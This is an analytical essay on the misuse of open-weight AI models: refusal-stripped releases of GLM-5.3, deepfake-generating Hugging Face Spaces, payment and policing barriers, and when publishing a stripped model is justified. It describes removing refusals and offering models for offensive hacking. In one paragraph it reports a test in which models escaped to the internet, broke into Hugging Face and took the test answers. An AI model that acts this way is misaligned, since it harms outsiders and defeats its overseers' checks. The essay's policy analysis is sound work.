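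To find out what people ask for, Bouchaud and Semenzin ran their own image-editing Spaces for a week. The Spaces logged each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. They received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages, of which 73% were sexual. Among the sexual requests, 83% (about 650, or six in ten of all requests) sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, and 95% of those people were women. About 53 of the sexual requests (6.7%) targeted a minor.

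These numbers count requests, not people. The researchers recorded no account details, so a small group of persistent users could have sent many of the requests, and some may have retried after an error message. It is also unclear how many of the pictures showed real people. Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because some Spaces are advertised as adult tools and theirs were not. I'd be careful about applying the figure to image editing in general, since people whose requests ChatGPT has refused have a particular reason to try Hugging Face.

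The test Spaces had a disclaimer telling users not to submit personal information or content they had no rights to, but hundreds of sexual requests arrived anyway. The notice didn't deter most of the people who sent something. Without a second set of Spaces that lacked the notice, nobody can tell whether it deterred others.

Hugging Face's policy bans sexual content made without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. On 30 July, Senator Margaret Hassan asked the company how it enforced those rules, in a letter published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). The letter cites press reports that Hugging Face had acknowledged a "gap" in some developers' safeguards and considered it technically impossible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform.

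A week later, AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically tests whether an app will produce such images, and said it had found Spaces that would. Both sides could be right, because checking every picture from 1.5 million Spaces, all built differently, is a much bigger job than testing each image-editing Space once before listing it. A single test would miss apps whose owners swap the model later, but it would still have caught any app that complied with a plain request.

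Pressure from payment companies has worked faster than platform rules, at least on a site that relied on those companies. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced a ban on models of real people in May 2025 because payment processors demanded changes. Users organised on the chat service Discord, downloaded the models and re-uploaded them to Hugging Face.

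Some of the new copies were easy to spot. In July 2025, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn of teenage celebrities?* found dozens of models on the site that were explicitly for making pornographic images of famous women, with file names that reflected this purpose. A search for obvious words would have found many of them.

*Characterizing Resource Sharing Practices* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) found that the people who make these images exchange tools, techniques and pictures across several platforms. More skilled users gravitate to forums such as 4chan, while less skilled users are more active on sites such as Reddit. Removal from one site therefore probably slows beginners who don't yet know where else to look the most.

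### GLM-5.3, from announcement to removal

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for about two weeks to finish its security checks and strengthen the safeguards. A researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, quoted by Reuters, believed that no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before (Baptista and Chen, 2026).

Z.AI said that software would screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, training would teach the model to reject malicious tasks, and only verified users would get its most sensitive hacking functions. Of these safeguards, only the trained refusals are part of the weights, so someone with a private copy can run the model without the others. Z.AI acknowledged in a post on X that it would not be able to control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public, as Axios reported in *A Chinese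 lab's new model*.

Some accounts give 25 August as the release date, but the German site KIberblick, which covered the release on 29 August, says the weights had been on Hugging Face since 28 August, two weeks after the announcement. Z.AI's partners therefore had at most two weeks to prepare for a model that can find many software flaws. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a single flaw before they publish it.

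Anthropic's tests in September showed that the refusals were not hard to get around, even after the delay. By early October someone had published a version with the refusals removed and marketed it for offensive hacking. Hugging Face took it down.

On 11 November, Stokel-Walker reported that the same publisher still had on the site another version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed. Anyone could download it after accepting some conditions. The publisher was also advertising an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot AI had released only that month.

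The models' labels don't fully explain which ones Hugging Face removed. Removing the first version because of its label and leaving the second, which was merely "abliterated", would match the wording of the policy. But Stokel-Walker also found a GLM-5.3 derivative from a different publisher that was still up, although its page described it as built for offensive cybersecurity. Its makers claimed that in tests it had produced working ransomware and keyloggers, programs that secretly record what a person types. Under the policy's wording, that is at least as clear a case for removal. Hugging Face didn't answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and not the others. It could as easily have been responding to a single complaint as applying a rule.

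In July, Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored". At five minutes a page, one person could look at all of them in about 540 hours, or 14 working weeks, so the number of pages is little excuse for not checking them. The company seems not to have decided which of these models break its rules.

A stricter policy would not stop a determined criminal, who could remove a model's refusals privately or use a copy that survives elsewhere. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that this is still different from distributing such models to everyone without restriction. Taking down the easily available copies would mainly deter people who want a model that works straight away.

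### Computing power

Anyone who downloads the file still needs a machine that can run it. According to KIberblick, GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory. A good gaming graphics card has about 24, so a person would need ten cards and a way to connect and power them. Removing the model's refusals doesn't make it smaller, and most people who download the stripped version could not run it at home.

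Hardware is a barrier only for tasks that need a very large model. A model with its refusals removed, running on a laptop, can write phishing emails. Someone who needs a large model can rent the hardware. The owner of the machines usually knows who is paying but has no routine way to see what the model writes. Companies with confidential data choose rented machines partly for that privacy.

Using a model through a provider is cheaper still. UK AISI calculated the cost of running a model for 100 million tokens on a long simulated attack. At the developers' advertised prices, it was about $85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far in the attack, but a user could buy more than 70 runs with it for the price of one with Opus.

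The cost of computing power is therefore a real obstacle for someone who needs a very capable model, wants nobody to see the requests and has little money, but not for a state intelligence service.

### Inference providers

A provider that hosts a model can restore some of the control its developer gave up by publishing the weights. It can require an account, filter both requests and answers, and keep a log. These measures work even if the model itself has no refusals, because the filters are separate software. The log may matter most, since police can request it.

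Safeguards at the hosting provider depend on the provider choosing to apply them. If 20 companies offer the same open-weight model and 19 of them filter requests, a misuser can go to the one that doesn't. Customers who have never been refused anything may not notice whether a provider filters, so the companies that do gain little from the expense.

Some companies sell models specifically for their lack of filters. In September 2026, the German technology news site heise online reported on a start-up that removes models' refusals and makes money from the result. According to the site, this helps security teams but also creates new risks of misuse. Customers of such a service don't have to do the technical work or supply the ten graphics cards themselves, so a model's size no longer gives the protection it otherwise would.

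Some barriers remain even when a start-up hosts the model. The start-up could keep records, and a customer who pays by card is easier to trace than someone running a model on a laptop. The start-up also depends on payment processors, which could put it under the same pressure as Civitai. A criminal who considers this would be better off running a smaller model at home, which gives the public some protection because the smaller model is less capable.

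Filters also hinder people who defend computers. In July 2026 an AI agent system broke into Hugging Face. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) recounts that the company's staff first tried and failed to analyse the intrusion with leading models behind commercial APIs. Such analysis requires submitting large amounts of real attack material, and Axios reports that the guardrails on American models blocked the requests. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead.

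Boudier works for Hugging Face, which benefits when companies run open-weight models themselves, but the problem he describes is plausible. A filter can detect attack code but not whether the sender is the attacker or the victim. The usual remedy is to verify defenders in advance and relax the filters for them. That doesn't help a company that learns only during an attack that it should have applied. The episode isn't an argument for removing models' refusals, though, since GLM-5.2 was compliant enough as Z.AI published it.

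### How long defenders have

Closed models have so far reached each new level of hacking skill before open-weight ones. Defenders with access to the closed models can use the interval to find and fix flaws. The table gives several estimates of how long this interval lasts, each based on an open-weight model and the closed model it roughly matched.

| Open-weight model | Closed model it roughly matched | Basis of the comparison | Gap |
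|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI, short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI, short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI, long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | CAISI, abilities overall | 6 months |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Fasano and colleagues, building exploits | Just under 5 months |
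| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | UK AISI, newer simulated networks | About 5 months |

UK AISI warned that its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag might not hold for the large jump in ability that closed models made in April 2026. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro suggest that it did hold, with a lag of about five months each time. The estimates depend on the test, however, because a model can catch up at one task while staying well behind at others. Fasano and colleagues found GLM-5.3 close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, but AsiaOne reports that the security company Irregular concluded in late October that the model still trails the leaders.

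Most defenders also get less time than the five-month gap implies. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. The five months help those organisations and anyone whose software they check. A small firm with its own unusual software may get no benefit before an equally capable model is available to everyone.

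Open-weight models also help defenders. According to Axios, Z.AI claims that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious or critical, in software including the Linux kernel, and it has offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Z.AI argues that small security teams should not have to depend on a few American companies for such tools. I find this a fairly persuasive reason to share the model with defenders, but a weaker reason to publish weights that anyone can strip of refusals, since Z.AI could have scanned the same projects on its own machines.

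Finding a flaw protects nobody until a programmer writes a fix and people install it. Suppose that a flaw affects a million computers and that each month the owners of half the remaining ones install the fix. After *m* months:

computers still exposed = 1,000,000 × 0.5ᵐ

After four months, 62,500 computers would still be exposed, and after seven months about 7,800. With these invented numbers, losing three months of head start leaves eight times as many computers exposed. The formula also underestimates how many machines stay exposed, because some never receive an update. A hospital scanner or a factory controller may run for years on software that its maker no longer supports, and a longer head start would not protect it.

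Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, expected capable models to shorten the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation, and worried most about known flaws that haven't been patched. A published fix can increase the risk for people who are slow to update, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw.

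Active defenders are a barrier to attacks on real networks, in addition to patches. UK AISI's simulated networks lack active defenders and don't penalise a model for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds there could still fail against a well-defended company, though it is hard to say how many companies are well defended.

By 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, according to the analyst Nathan Lambert, as cited on the blog of the web host Donweb. Lambert takes this as a reason to doubt calls for banning open-weight models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but a month is short, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used. It is also unclear whether a stripped model was involved in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. In August,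 researchers at the security company Dream reported that the attacker had used open-source AI agents, but Axios' account of their findings doesn't mention a stripped one.

### Materials, money and the police

The most destructive misuse requires much more than an answer from a model. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon still needs organisms or genetic material, equipment and practical skill. Most large companies that make DNA to order compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. These checks can stop an order from someone who has excellent instructions but no laboratory affiliation. But screening has been largely voluntary, so the companies that do it least well limit the protection it provides. It also doesn't stop someone who already has access to the organism at work.

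Chemical sellers play a similar role for explosives. A 2019 EU regulation bars members of the public from buying certain ingredients above set concentrations without a licence, and it requires sellers to report suspicious purchases within 24 hours. These rules apply whether the buyer's recipe came from a model with its refusals removed or from another source. The barrier is weaker for ingredients with ordinary household uses, because sellers have no reason to question a small purchase.

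Both controls work best against beginners, who are also the people a stripped model could help most. An expert needs the model less and is more likely to have a credible reason to order the materials. Physical controls therefore address more of the risk than a count of the model's dangerous answers would suggest. They would be less effective if models could guide a beginner in using substitutes for the controlled materials, so developers can't rely on these controls indefinitely.

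A model with its refusals removed can write 10,000 convincing scam messages in an evening, but the fraudster still has to collect the money. Each payment passes through a bank, which can delay it, warn the customer or freeze the account that receives it. British banks have a financial reason to do this because, since October 2024, payment companies have had to reimburse most victims tricked into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving companies sharing the cost. The rules don't cover international transfers or cryptocurrency payments, and some fraud doesn't involve a bank transfer, such as persuading an employee to hand over a password.

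The police can act on all of these, mostly when a plan takes time and leaves traces. They have many chances to notice a plot that involves buying chemicals, renting a garage and talking to friends. A stripped model on a private machine removes one chance, because it leaves no record with a company. It may remove another if the plotter asks the model for advice instead of a friend.

### Harms with no later barrier

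A misuser can cause some harms with the model's output alone. The table lists what else a misuser would need for each harm and who could intervene.

| Harm | What the misuser still needs | Who could still prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical attack | Materials, equipment and practical skill | Suppliers, DNA-synthesis companies, police |
| Network break-in | An unpatched flaw, and time before anyone notices | Software makers, the network's own staff |
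| Fraud | A victim who pays, and an account for the money | Banks, email and telephone companies |
| Propaganda | An audience | Social media companies |
| Sexual deepfake | Nothing | Nobody, though platforms can limit how far it spreads |
| Child sexual abuse material | Nothing | Nobody, though police can act against people who hold it |
| Encouraging an isolated user towards violence or self-harm | Nothing | Friends, family or a doctor, if they find out |

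To make a sexual deepfake, a person needs a photograph of the victim, and most people have put one online. Limits on chemical sales and software patches, which can hinder other kinds of misuse, don't help here. The person may not need money, since the Spaces that AI Forensics tested were free. The picture can do harm as soon as someone threatens to send it, even if it never appears on a website.

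Takedown requests and prosecutions come after a sexual deepfake has been made, and they depend on the victim finding out. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) cites an estimate that women and girls are the targets of 99% of these deepfakes. Few of the targets are famous. Recognisable people accounted for only 3.6% of the requests Bouchaud and Semenzin collected, so a filter that blocks celebrities' names and faces would protect almost none of the people at risk.

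The same lack of later barriers explains why child-protection groups focus on what happens before release. Internet Watch Foundation's *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026) calls for developers to build safety into models before publishing them and for independent auditors to check at every stage. For these images, the hosting platform may be the last organisation that can prevent the harm, and a Space that a moderator leaves up for a week can serve many requests.

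Conversations that encourage violence or self-harm are even harder to interrupt. No shop or bank will ever see the cheerful encouragement from stripped models that worried the counterterrorism researcher Samuel Hunter. A hosted chatbot can direct a user in crisis to a helpline, and its operator can check the log for warning signs, but a person who talks to a stripped model at home has neither protection.

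## When is research a good reason to publish a stripped model?

Research is often a good reason to remove a model's refusals, but it is a weaker reason to let anyone download the result, because most of the research doesn't need a public release. A "for research only" notice on the download page obscures the fact that removing the refusals and publishing the model are separate decisions.

### What people want stripped models for

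Security testers, who break into clients' systems with permission, need attack code that works. Noam Schwartz, chief executive of the AI security company Alice, told NPR that models without guardrails can help with security research and with catching criminals. Samuel Hunter, a counterterrorism researcher, said that police may use a modified model to simulate possible terrorist attacks. Testing a model that refuses to answer reveals little about what a lone plotter could get from a modified model on a laptop.

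Other researchers study refusal itself. Comparing a stripped model with its original is the most direct way to find out what refusal training changed, and such comparisons revealed the unexplained drop on TruthfulQA. Outsiders also depend on published copies for much of what they know. Sokhansanj's 20 stripped models and the two in the Tech Against Terrorism pilot all came from public download sites. Without such copies, the public would rely far more on what AI companies chose to report.

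Cautious models also refuse ordinary work. In the terrorism pilot, a user who claimed to be a researcher got help less than half the time, and a historian or a crime novelist can expect similar trouble. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports a developer's claim that Kimi K3 fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to work on. That is one person's account, and Kimi K3 is an ordinary open-weight model, so the example is a better argument for having a choice of models than for stripping them.

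Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops refusal-removal software, told NPR that AI models are tools for processing and retrieving information, much like search engines, and that criminals will use them as they use other tools. Weidmann is more bothered that a "very small set of entities" decides what people may ask, and argues that existing power structures will become permanent if only the powerful have unrestricted models.

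The premise about power has some support. OpenAI, Anthropic and the government testers they admit can run the companies' models with the safeguards off, but a journalist or a three-person security firm can't. If nobody outside those organisations may use an unrestricted model, they alone will decide which questions deserve an answer, and they will sometimes be wrong.

The comparison with search engines helps Weidmann's case less. A search company runs its engine on its own machines, removes some illegal results and keeps records that the police can request, so a search engine is more like a hosted model than a stripped one run at home. A search engine also doesn't adapt its results to a user's plan over a long conversation, or praise the plan. The complaint about a few companies is harder to answer, but people can escape one company's rules by choosing another developer's model or altering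 their own copy. Publishing a finished stripped model gives that freedom to people who lack the skill to alter one. This is a real benefit, but it is also the main reason to worry about publishing.

Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research helped establish the scientific basis for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn."

### What the Hugging Face break-in supports

Supporters of open models often cite the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, when closed models would not help the victim and a Chinese open-weight model did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms that the guardrails on leading closed models blocked its analysis of the attack. DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies those models as Claude Opus and Fable. The team ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead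 of days. None of the attacker's data, or the credentials in it, left the company.

But GLM-5.2 still had its refusals, so nobody at Hugging Face needed a stripped model. The block may also have come from separate filters around the closed models rather than from the models' own refusals. Stripping a model wouldn't remove a filter on another company's server, but you can avoid the filter by running any sufficiently helpful model on your own machines.

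People drew different lessons from the episode. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, on the advantage of working "without asking anyone's permission". David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, concluded that guardrails had "actually impaired defensive security" and saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle. Willison called the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. Hugging Face was more cautious in its own disclosure, although its business depends on open models. The company described the incident as "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised other companies to vet a capable model and have it ready before an attack.

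Hugging Face had guessed that the attacker was using either a jailbroken closed model or an unrestricted open-weight one. Five days later, Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the attack had come from an internal OpenAI test with safeguards removed. The models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face and took the answers to the test. The episode gives defenders a good reason to want a helpful model on their own machines, but it also shows that research without safeguards can harm outsiders even if nobody publishes any weights.

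### A reason to make one is not a reason to publish it

Schwartz's company, Alice, stripped six families of models to compare how they answered. It had to make stripped models to do this, but it didn't need to publish them.

Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish acted on that distinction in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023). They removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 2-Chat to show that releasing weights makes safety training ineffective against misuse, and they urged Meta to reconsider its releases. They published their results but kept the altered weights within their research group and withheld the training data and exact methods. They thought the basic idea, the cost and the results were enough to convince people, but admitted that even this might inspire imitators.

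Because the team withheld the altered models, other researchers couldn't examine them or check the results on the same files. One reader who wanted a better safety test asked whether the team would at least release its questions, which it had offered to share on request. Still, the main claim reached its intended audience, and other researchers have since confirmed it many times.

Removing refusals takes little skill, time or money, which weakens the argument that publishing a stripped model helps research. If anyone with modest skill can strip a model, most AI research groups can too, and a ready-made copy saves them only a little time and money. If removal is difficult, a published copy is much more useful to researchers and fraudsters alike. A publisher therefore can't easily claim that a release is harmless because anyone could have made it, while also claiming that it is valuable because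 researchers couldn't make it themselves.

Some researchers do need a model that somebody else has stripped. A counterterrorism institute may know a great deal about bomb plots but employ nobody who can alter a model. Stripping the same model twice may give slightly different results, so another team needs the identical file to check a surprising finding properly. And a researcher who wants to know how dangerous the circulating models are has to test those models, though this reason applies only because somebody has already published them.

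### "Similar models already exist"

Publishers often defend a release by arguing that its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what people can already download, is small. This defence is usually sound for one more copy of a common stripped model, because someone who wants that model can get it elsewhere in minutes.

The trouble starts when every publisher reasons this way. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that hosting platforms find and remove each posting of a model with a 90% chance, independently of the others. The *n*th posting then raises the chance that at least one survives by:

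added chance of survival = 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹

The first posting adds 10 percentage points to the chance that at least one copy survives, the tenth adds about 4, and the fiftieth adds only 0.06. With 50 postings, the chance is 99.5%. Yet each of the 50 publishers can truthfully say that withdrawing their own copy, with the other 49 still up, would lower that figure by only 0.06 points. The shares they would admit to add up to about 3 points, so no publisher takes responsibility for the other 96.5.

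The assumption of independence is unrealistic, for the reasons given earlier, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact numbers. It appears whenever many people supply the same thing and any one of them is enough. Unlike an appeal to each publisher's conscience, a platform-wide rule can address the total.

The defence also depends on what counts as similar. Thousands of stripped models existed when Z.AI released GLM-5.3, but none had its hacking ability, so whoever published the first stripped version of GLM-5.3 could not fairly justify it by pointing to the others.

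That publisher's better reply is that the original GLM-5.3 was already available to everyone, and that removing its refusals may give little extra help to an attacker who doesn't state a motive.

Delaying the release of a stripped model matters while software makers are still fixing flaws, even though somebody else would probably have made one soon. 商傳媒 (2026), a Taiwanese news outlet, reports that a start-up launched a stripped version on 31 August, the same month in which Z.AI published the weights. The first publisher can therefore argue that its release only brought forward something inevitable, but the start-up sold access to its version, so that launch did not give people a free download.

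Researchers who accept the marginal-risk argument can still decide against publishing. Lermen and colleagues wrote that the harm from a leak of their models would depend on which comparable models were public. They judged the risk of direct misuse to be low, partly because other people had already released versions of Llama 2 that answered most harmful requests, but they still kept the weights private. Even a small added risk needs some benefit to justify it, and they could make their point without releasing the weights.

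In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) withheld five stripped models because Google's Gemma policy "may forbid" redistributing them. Young had found no public equivalent for five others, and put these behind an automatic gate that "does not limit who can obtain the weights".

### The dispute over GPT-4chan

Hugging Face faced nearly all of these arguments in 2022. Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a YouTube channel, had further trained the open base model GPT-J on posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces*. He let the resulting model, GPT-4chan, post more than 30,000 messages on the forum. He released a video about the project on 3 June, according to The Gradient. Anyone could download the model's weights from Hugging Face.

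GPT-4chan was built on GPT-J, which had no trained refusals to remove, so it was not a stripped model. But its publisher also cited research as a reason for releasing it, and the platform had to decide how much weight to give that reason.

Hugging Face at first left GPT-4chan up. Delangue disapproved of the experiment but explained that the model card and the video had clearly warned about the model's problems, and that the company had stopped visitors from trying it on the page. The disclaimers thus helped keep the model online. Delangue also saw research value in the model. It had beaten GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, which suggested that the test was a limited measure of truthfulness.

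KCramer opened the public discussion in *Decision to Post*, accepting that someone might train and test such a model but asking why Kilcher had let it post unfiltered. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and safety researcher, also accepted making the model but objected to unrestricted access, and proposed copying the rules for sensitive medical data, under which applicants describe their research and sign an agreement. One medical dataset also requires a course in research ethics.

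Kilcher asked for a concrete harm that GPT-4chan made possible and that GPT-J, or an even simpler program, did not. This marginal-risk argument had some force, because GPT-J was free and its users could have trained it on the same posts, though they would have had to do that work. Another participant replied that GPT-4chan produced abuse more readily than other models, and that the main danger was generating it automatically on a large scale, which Kilcher had just demonstrated.

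Hugging Face hurriedly built an access gate, then blocked downloads. By then, people had downloaded the model more than 1,000 times, according to Fortune (2022). Kilcher, posting as ykilcher in *Conditions for availability*, offered to accept any conditions, warnings or registration that Hugging Face wanted. Another participant suggested a stronger gate that required users to state their research plans. Hugging Face appreciated the research interest but decided to block the model indefinitely because it could find no licence or gate that would "ensure" that people used the model only for research.

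No gate could meet that standard for downloadable files. The medical datasets don't meet it either, because doctors can break the agreements they sign. The data owners rely on applicants having careers and institutional positions to lose, and they accept the remaining risk for the sake of the research. Hugging Face could have done the same. Instead, it blocked access after copies had already spread elsewhere, so the block mainly affected researchers who would have followed the rules. An employee acknowledged that Kilcher had contacted the company a few weeks before the release, and that it should have asked him for a delay.

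The company has not applied the 2022 standard consistently. Four years later it hosted thousands of stripped models, many without even an automatic gate, and no licence ensures that people use the models only for research. The company may have treated GPT-4chan differently because its maker had already used it on people who hadn't agreed to take part.

Hundreds of researchers signed a statement on 21 June condemning Kilcher's deployment of the model. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* quotes Dustin Tran, then at Google Brain, who opposed the unrestricted deployment but thought a public letter against one independent researcher was excessive. Fair or not, the letter could affect Kilcher because he was publicly known and had a reputation to protect, which is not true of most people who publish stripped models today.

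### Ways to share less

A researcher can publish findings and withhold the weights, as Lermen and colleagues did. This works well when the aim is to warn policymakers or measure how much a model's behaviour changes. It works less well for interpretability research (the study of a model's inner workings), because other teams need a model to examine.

Vetted access gives the weights to people who have shown who they are and what they intend to study. Oakden-Rayner's proposal would let them do almost any research, but it would exclude hobbyists, students without a supervisor's backing and researchers from institutions the panel doesn't know. Weidmann's objection also applies, since somebody has to decide who counts as a researcher. Any recipient could also leak the weights, as happened with LLaMA.

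Vetted defenders usually get access to a closed model with relaxed filters, but not to its weights. PromptArmor, a security company, notes that Anthropic's verification programme covers its Opus and Sonnet models but not Fable 5, and that some security teams say even the models with relaxed guardrails still block their work. To use Fable 5, customers must let Anthropic log their requests and have people review them. A company under attack may be unable to accept that if its own logs contain passwords and customer records. PromptArmor therefore considers it sensible to vet a self-hosted model in advance, but doesn't see open-weight models as a complete solution, because a downloaded model might contain a hidden backdoor.

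In supervised hosting, researchers send requests to a stripped model that stays on the host's machines. This would be enough for most tests of behaviour, including those with simulated attackers, and the host could cut off a user who misled it. The host could also let approved researchers analyse the weights without downloading them. Supervised hosting works worst for users who can't share their data, such as a police force with details of a live investigation.

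The start-up that sells access to a stripped GLM-5.3 shows that a company can host a model without closely supervising its use. The start-up blocks child sexual abuse text and self-harm content, and its model can't make images or video, according to 商傳媒, but it advertises the model for offensive hacking as well as for testing AI systems. One investor warned of a grey market for companies that want jailbroken models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, objected that US companies were selling dangerous capabilities without any oversight. Whether such a service is better than a public download depends on what the host chooses to check, such as whether a customer who asks for an exploit has permission to attack the target.

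| Way of sharing | Research it allows | Whom it excludes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results without weights | Learning from the findings and acting on them | Anyone who wants to test the same model | Readers have to trust the team |
| Weights for vetted researchers | Nearly all, including interpretability | Hobbyists, many students, people in a hurry | One recipient can leak the files |
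| Supervised hosting | Tests of behaviour and simulated attacks | People who can't share their data | The host has to supervise in earnest |
| Automatic gate | All | Only people unwilling to log in | It keeps a list but stops almost nobody |
| Open publication | All | Nobody | The publisher can't reverse it |

Publishing a stripped model openly is easiest to justify when the model is old or weak, equally capable stripped versions are already common, and the research needs the weights themselves. A graduate student who posts a stripped version of a small 2024 model so that others can check a finding about refusal adds very little to what a fraudster can already get. The first stripped version of a leading model could help researchers in the same way, but whoever posts it has to weigh that benefit against the harm that others could do with it. A researcher with such a model would do better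 to publish the results at once and give the weights only to teams that need them, at least until software makers have had time to fix the flaws the model can find.
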